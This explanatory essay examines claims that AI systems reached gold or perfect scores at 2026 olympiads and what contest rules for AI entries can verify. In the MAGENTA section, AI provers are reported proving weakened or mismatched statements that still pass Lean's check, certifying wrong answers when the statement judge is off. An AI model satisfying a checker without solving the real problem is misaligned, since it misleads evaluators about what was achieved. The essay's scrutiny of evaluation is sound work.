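| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
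| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

Cline's headline was about DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, at a cost of 12 cents. The model's weights are public, and Cline says DeepSeek did not train it specifically for Olympiad problems.

V4 Flash solved only three problems completely. The other nine of its 30 points came from partial marks, and two fewer points would have put it at silver level. The same is true of V4 Pro and MiMo. Unofficial markers are least reliable when they give partial marks, and Cline's markers gave a lot of them. Ten of the 48 marks in the table (21%) are between 3 and 6, compared with 5% of the official marks in 2005.

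That comparison is suggestive, but the 2026 coordinators did give such marks. According to the IMO, two of the Chinese contestants received 3 and 4 on problem 3. So V4 Flash's 3 on that problem is not implausible, though only a coordinator could say whether its attempt contained the ideas that earned those points.

Selecting the best marks may also have raised the total. After a first round exposed bugs in its software, Cline ran every model several times and took the best mark on each problem. The resulting total can exceed the score of any single run. But Cline calls the 30 points the score of one "run", so it is unclear whether V4 Flash ever scored 30 in a single run. The listed price covers only the best run.

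The claim of "gold for 12 cents" is therefore uncertain. The marks for complete solutions are more reliable, and they are impressive on their own at that price. A year earlier, none of the first five public models that MathArena tested had completely solved any 2025 problem.

### MAGENTA: a proof in prose and a proof in Lean

Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, tried to combine the two ways of answering. Their system starts from the problem in prose and returns both an informal solution and a formal one. It passes the work between several models:

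1. A reasoning model writes a solution in prose. For the IMO this was K2-Horizon-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters.
2. A second model translates the problem, with the proposed answer filled in, into a Lean statement.
3. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decides whether the statement matches the problem and the answer. If it doesn't, the second model tries again.
4. A prover writes the Lean proof, using the prose as a plan. Lean and SafeVerify check the result.
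5. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the fault lies in the Lean code or in the mathematics. Faulty code goes back to the prover, and faulty mathematics goes back to the reasoning model.

A problem from another contest, the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), illustrates the last step. It asks for the number of rearrangements of six objects that restore the original order when applied six times. K2-Horizon-7B misread six as seven and answered 1. The Lean statement correctly used six applications but paired them with the wrong answer, so it was false. The prover followed the prose solution and proved a theorem about seven applications, a mismatch that SafeVerify is designed to catch. The judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the reasoning model found the correct answer, 396, on its next attempt.

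Passing Lean's check would have meant much less without the judge that checked the statements. On the 30 AIME problems, Leang and colleagues switched that judge off and accepted the first statement that Lean could read. The system then returned 11 checked proofs, five of which certified a wrong answer. Three of those five proved a weakened version of the problem. With the judge on, the system returned 19 checked proofs, all with correct answers.

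For the IMO, the team added a final judge, the much larger K2-Horizon-375B, because the prose and the Lean proof did not always agree. The judge compared the two and sent the solution back if the Lean proof left out a substantial part of the prose argument. A solution counted only if it passed both this check and Lean's. MAGENTA solved all six problems by this standard. It revised its mathematics 5.7 times per problem on average, and most often on problems 3 and 6. The feedback contributed far more than extra attempts did, since only one problem ended in a checked proof when the system made 8 to 16 fresh attempts at each problem without feedback.

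The final judge guards against a valid Lean file being paired with a different argument in prose. As Leang and colleagues describe it, the judge mainly looks for prose arguments that are missing from the Lean proof. An Olympiad marker worries about the opposite case, where the prose skips a step that only the Lean proof supplies.

The team therefore had the prose marked by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which compared it with reference solutions, and independently by a former IMO medallist. The paper claims six solved problems but reports no marks from either, so readers cannot tell what score each gave. The paper says Codex was to follow the official marking scheme, but the IMO does not publish it. Some of the reference solutions also came from Kimi K3, the model that lost seven points in Cline's test, though those may have been different proofs.

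The paper prints all six solutions, which appear to be complete, so readers can judge the prose themselves. The solution to problem 2 places the triangle in coordinates, turns each angle condition into an equation, and adds suitable multiples of three equations to get the result. The decisive step is a long algebraic expansion, for which the solution omits the working. Expanding by hand confirms the step, and a proof-assistant tactic such as `ring` could confirm it at once.

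The solution to problem 6 is more inventive. Each term of the sequence is the next number that shares a factor with every earlier term. The proof shows that only primes below some bound *B* matter. Adding *B*!, the product of all whole numbers up to *B*, changes none of these common factors, so the pattern of terms repeats after *B*!. This distance can be far larger than necessary. If the sequence starts with 2, its terms are the even numbers and the pattern repeats after 2, but the proof uses 12!, or 479,001,600. The solution would lose no marks for this, because the problem requires only some distance that works.

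Leang and colleagues call K2-Horizon-7B the smallest reported reasoning model to solve all six problems, but it worked with a translator of 32 billion parameters, a prover of 119 billion and a final judge of 375 billion. The intermediate judge scored 30 by itself in Cline's test. Leang and colleagues also say that their result surpasses leading closed models, which can't be right, because their total was 42 and Anthropic and Cline had both already reported 42 for such models. They don't give the date of the run, and public solutions had been available since July.

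### The claims side by side

The table shows what AFP, Anthropic, Cline and Leang and colleagues report. A dash means the account omits that detail. Every system received the problems in prose, except possibly Das's four models, whose input AFP does not describe.

| System | Output | Selection | Time or computation | Marker | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 | – | – | Time limit, length not given | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu | Model promised |
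| Celia | – | – | Time limit, length not given | IMO organisers, on Xiaohongshu's general account | – |
| Das's four models, including Axiom Math's | – | – | – | – | Scores |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prose | None; one attempt repeated after running out of tokens | 256,000 tokens per attempt | Three models; experts for 6 of 24 proofs | Method |
| Cline's eight models | Prose | Best mark on each problem | $0.12 to $17.20 for the best run | Two models, with a third for disagreements | Solutions and records |
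| MAGENTA | Prose and Lean | First solution to pass every check | Up to 32 attempts at the mathematics | Lean and a model; then Codex and a former medallist, marks not given | Six prose solutions |

Xiaohongshu had a better marker for dots-note-3.0 than Anthropic had for Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic gave a better description of what it had marked.

### Which complaints from 2025 still applied?

The volunteer grader who wrote *IMO 2025* wanted an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the conditions. If AFP's account is right, the 2026 terms partly meet this request, because they applied to more than one company and ruled out human help. The length of the time limit and the rules on attempts and tools should have been just as easy to report. Xiaohongshu's phrase "official judging" does not make clear whether the solutions went through the full official process or only to a couple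 of coordinators.

Selection was a smaller problem for Anthropic's score than for any score in 2025, and Cline disclosed that it had picked the best marks. Costs had also become easier to find. Cline listed a price for every model, whereas Davis and Marcus had asked OpenAI and DeepMind for their costs without success.

Lean results were no easier to compare than before. Myers had asked all developers to use the same formal statements, but MAGENTA wrote its own. The paper does not print them, so readers cannot compare them with the official problems or with whatever statements AxiomProver used.

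The announcements also came before the end of the one-week wait that coordinators had generally favoured in 2025. The 2026 contest ended on 20 July, and both Chinese companies had announced their scores by 22 July, though they may have had permission to announce early.

### Who was first?

Xiaohongshu itself claimed only that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process", as AFP quotes it. This is probably true, but official marking of AI systems had begun only a year earlier, with an "inaugural cohort" that included Google DeepMind (2025).

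Richard Chen went further than the original claim when he wrote that an AI model had achieved a perfect score at the IMO for the first time, and he credited only dots-note-3.0. AFP also named Celia. The order of two announcements in the same week does not show which system finished first, and the companies would have been working on the problems at about the same time.

Axiom Math has the earliest reported total of 42 for solutions in Lean, if its system submitted Lean proofs and Das's account is accurate. MAGENTA came later, since its paper cites work from August.

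No one can establish which model first got a perfect score under unofficial marking. Anyone could give the problems to a public model as soon as the exam was over, and by 23 July Das had credited four models with full marks. Anthropic published its card a day later, without stating when Opus 5 wrote its proofs.

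## 2025 to 2026: the rules contests wrote for AI entries

The IMO's 2026 terms for marking AI solutions became public only through a company's description. Several other contests put their own terms in writing after the 2025 dispute, which makes it easier to see what an organiser can check and what it has to take on trust. One of the first was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The 2025 IOI began in Bolivia in late July, about a week after the IMO announcements.

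### The informatics olympiad's terms

When the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) met, its president, Sun Teck Tan, mentioned that AI companies would be competing that week. The plan had come out of sponsorship talks that did not involve the committee. According to the minutes (IOI, 2025), Benjamin Burton, a former president, cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning. People there had objected to the secrecy and short notice, and had wanted attention to stay on the students.

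The IOI soon faced the same complaints. IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025) record that national team leaders repeatedly objected to the lack of transparency, and that Tan apologised. One company was competing on site and four remotely, including OpenAI, which was also a new IOI sponsor. Leaders asked twice how much the companies were paying and were not given a figure, although the treasurer told the committee that the sums were substantial.

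During the contest, the committee accepted these terms for the companies:

- The IOI had to approve any announcement, and companies had to wait until a week after the closing ceremony.
- An announcement should not mention other AI companies.
- The on-site entrant could say that IOI staff had verified that there was no meaningful human help.
- Remote entrants had to say that nobody had verified or supervised this, because the IOI relied on "the honour system".
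- The committee asked all entrants to describe every human interaction with their systems in as much detail as possible.

The wording required of remote entrants would have prevented much of the argument over DeepMind's phrase "officially graded", because it separates a confirmed score from unconfirmed working conditions. But the terms did not require companies to publish their scores, so a company could leave a poor result unreported.

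OpenAI published its result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*, OpenAI's system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 contestants, and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said that it had beaten every other AI entrant. Hsu's claim seems to conflict with the ban on mentioning other companies, and it is hard to check because the other entrants did not have to reveal their scores.

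Marking a programming contest is easy because a computer runs each submitted program on hidden tests. It is harder to make sure that nobody helps an AI system running on a company's own computers. The IOI's scientific committee therefore recommended accepting only on-site results as official. Companies would bring their own hardware, and the IOI would enforce the limits. In a straw poll, 32 people favoured future AI contests and one opposed them, and there was strong support for allowing only on-site entries.

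By the following winter, the IOI had still not decided whether to hold an AI contest at IOI 2026. According to its *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*, Tan said the intention was to hold one, and the secretary replied that the committee had not agreed to it. The committee set up a working group, and one member stressed the need for a clear plan by June.

### 1,800 programs for each problem

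At IOI 2026, NVIDIA ran an AI system while the contestants were working. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best contestant's 498.27. The paper labels the run unofficial and unsupervised, much as the IOI had required remote entrants to do the year before.

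Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem and see the score of each. NVIDIA's system kept to the same limit but generated 1,800 programs per problem, using up to 760 GPUs. In each of the first four rounds, it generated 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the fifth, it generated 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had created, and submitted the ten that did best.

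A limit on submissions therefore does not limit attempts. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that resources were unequal in the comparison with contestants, and their figures show by how much.

They also ran a simpler version of the procedure five times after the contest. Its scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. Every run scored far above the gold threshold, but at least one scored below the best contestant. The repeated runs therefore support the gold-level result more strongly than the claim to have beaten every human.

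### Who can win an award at the AI olympiad?

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence wrote the most detailed rules. Its contestants are students who solve machine-learning tasks, and in 2026 it added a separate AI Models Track to its contest in Astana, Kazakhstan. Under the rules, AI systems receive the students' tasks at the start of each round and have two six-hour sessions of three tasks each.

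An entrant may run its system on any hardware, but the code the system submits runs on a standard machine at Kaggle. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, scores every entry the same way. Entrants must declare whether they used the internet, search tools, multiple agents, private tools or human-written prompts. IOAI also expects them to publish their costs in dollars, the number of tokens used and the time taken.

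A person may start the system with a prompt supplied by IOAI and, if it stops, enter a second supplied prompt telling it to continue. People may watch the output and restart a failed service, but may not correct or improve an answer.

Only open-weight and publicly accessible models can win awards, because the jury must be able to reproduce their results independently. Private models still appear in the ranking for reference. The unreleased models that OpenAI and DeepMind used for the 2025 IMO would have been ineligible for awards under this rule.

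As another check, an entrant that wants an award gives selected jury members a confidential record of both sessions, according to the questions and answers in IOAI's *AI Model Track*. The record includes the model's inputs and outputs, its tool use and any human-written system prompts. It could reveal that a person had stepped in, but the company produces the record itself. A rerun doesn't depend on the company's records, though it can't show whether anyone helped during the original session. The jury would need both checks to be reasonably confident.

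The jury may also include one representative from each entrant, with IOAI's approval. This comes uncomfortably close to letting developers judge their own systems, which Myers and Buzzard wanted to rule out. The risk is smaller here because Kaggle computes the scores and IOAI's board and scientific committee make the binding decisions.

### Failures under a pseudonym

IOAI does not let entrants withdraw after taking part in a session, which prevents the silent withdrawals Tao had warned about. After seeing their results privately, entrants have 48 hours to choose whether to appear under their own name or a pseudonym (those who choose a pseudonym cannot receive an award). Readers can therefore count the poor results but may not know which entrants produced them.

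A large company could exploit this. Each organisation may enter up to three systems, and a company with more than 500 employees may register each division led by a vice-president as a separate organisation. With four such divisions, it could enter twelve systems, publish the best division's results under its own name and leave the rest under pseudonyms.

IOAI adjusts each score relative to the best AI score on that task, then publishes only percentiles rather than individual scores. Readers can see from the ranking which system did better, but not whether any system did well. For example, if the adjustment divides by the best score, and the best system earns 40 points out of 100 while another earns 20, they count as 100% and 50%, the same as if they had earned 90 and 45.

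Only IOAI may compare the AI systems with the students, and only "in bounded form". This should prevent some exaggerated headlines, but "gold" could still mislead people because, unlike a gold-level score at the IMO, it goes to the best of the eligible AI systems, even if every student did better.

Each organisation can enter one system for free, or two if it is a sponsor, and each additional system costs €25,000. The fees go to the organiser, so no entrant hires its own judges.

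The documents are inconsistent about whether winners receive medals or certificates. IOAI's *Rules & Format* warned that the rules might change before the event to remove inconsistencies. The awards and final report were scheduled for September 2026, but no results seem to have been widely reported, so it is unclear who entered or how well the checks worked.

### Final answers on a fixed machine

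In the smaller contests of the AIMO Prize, teams submit the system itself. Kaggle runs each team's open model on problems the team has not seen, using a fixed amount of computing power, and compares its final answers with the correct ones. The answers are whole numbers, so nobody has to mark a proof.

Running every system on the same hardware removes guesswork about how much computation each one used, but it also rewards engineering, because faster software lets a model do more reasoning in the same time. NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, about the company's win in an earlier AIMO contest, describes one technique that made its model 1.5 times as fast and another that added a further factor of 1.8, or 2.7 times altogether. The hardware limit also excludes the largest models, so the contest does not measure the best that AI can do.

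Teams see their scores on one set of problems during the contest and can adjust their systems to suit it. To guard against this, a second, unseen set decides the final ranking. NVIDIA's model did better on the second set than on the first, which suggests that it had not merely been tuned to the first.

By 1 December 2025, early in the third contest, open models had answered 38 of 50 problems correctly, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025). This 76% score isn't comparable with 76% of the marks at an IMO. A system that answered 2,112 to the 2025 tiling problem without giving a reason would get full credit in a contest like this but at most one point from an IMO coordinator. Three of the six IMO problems in 2026 asked only for a proof, so an AIMO contest could not use them without changing the question.

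Final answers also make it much easier to choose among a system's attempts. Suppose a system finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts, and each of six wrong answers turns up in 10%. If it makes 32 independent attempts and submits the most common answer, it will be right more than 95% of the time. Proofs are harder to count this way because two proofs of the same result may look completely different.

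### What the linguistics jury saw

A contest based on the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL) allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of marking. Contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples, and earn marks for both their answers and their explanations of the rules. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues report in *The IOL-AI Challenge* that IOL members uploaded the problems while they were still confidential. Teams submitted public code, which the organisers ran offline for up to 30 minutes on a single GPU.

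The 46 teams made 731 submissions. The winner scored 19.8 on the automatic marking, while the organisers' best example system scored 9.4 with the same model. As in the AIMO contests, how a team ran its model greatly affected its score.

Sánchez and colleagues also tested larger models without these limits. The olympiad's jury then marked solutions from five systems with the scheme it used for students, without knowing which system had written each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold threshold of 70, and would have come fourth among the 255 contestants.

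The jury ranked the five systems in the same order as the automatic marking had, but with much wider gaps between their scores. It gave the two strongest about 4 points more than the automatic marking had, and the other three about 13 points less. Weak systems had received partial credit for wrong answers, which they explained badly. Some models also gave contradictory explanations of the same feature of a language, which nobody would notice from the final answers.

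Part of the difference may also come from how problems were weighted. The full paper, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), reports that the automatic score weighted all problems equally, whereas the jury gave more points for harder ones. Even so, the comparison suggests that scoring final answers can rank systems correctly but misstate the gaps between them.

| Contest | Are failures public? | Can outsiders rerun the system? | Who marks, and who pays? |
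|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | Not required | Not required | Automatic tests; AI companies paid the IOI undisclosed sums |
| IOAI 2026 | Yes, but possibly under a pseudonym | Only open or publicly accessible models | Kaggle scores, IOAI's jury verifies; entrants pay for extra systems |
| AIMO contests | Yes, on a public leaderboard | Yes, where teams share their models and code | Automatic check of answers; XTX Markets funds the prize |
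| IOL-AI 2026 | Yes | Yes, for the contest entries | Automatic scores, then the IOL jury for five systems; payment not stated |

### What a report needs before its score can be compared

1. When the system received the problems, and whether it could have seen them before. IOL-AI used problems that were still confidential.
2. Every human action during the run. IOAI allows only its own prompts and the restarting of failed services.
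3. The tools and outside material the system used, as in IOAI's declaration.
4. The hardware, running time and cost. The AIMO contests fix the computing power, and IOAI expects entrants to publish their costs.
5. The number of attempts the system made and submitted, and how it chose between them. The IOI's limit of 50 covers only submissions.
6. The results of every system and run, including failures. IOAI does not allow withdrawals.
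7. Who marked the work, under what scheme, and who paid them. The IOL jury used its normal scheme and did not know which system it was marking.
8. The mark for each problem, and whether it was for a proof or only an answer. AIMO marks answers, while IOAI's percentiles conceal the marks altogether.
9. The solutions and, where possible, the system. IOL-AI required public code.
10. For Lean proofs, the formal statements. IOAI scores every entry in the same environment, and the equivalent in Lean would be for every system to prove the same statements.
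11. Which of these details someone outside the company checked. The IOI told remote entrants to state plainly that nobody had verified the absence of human help.
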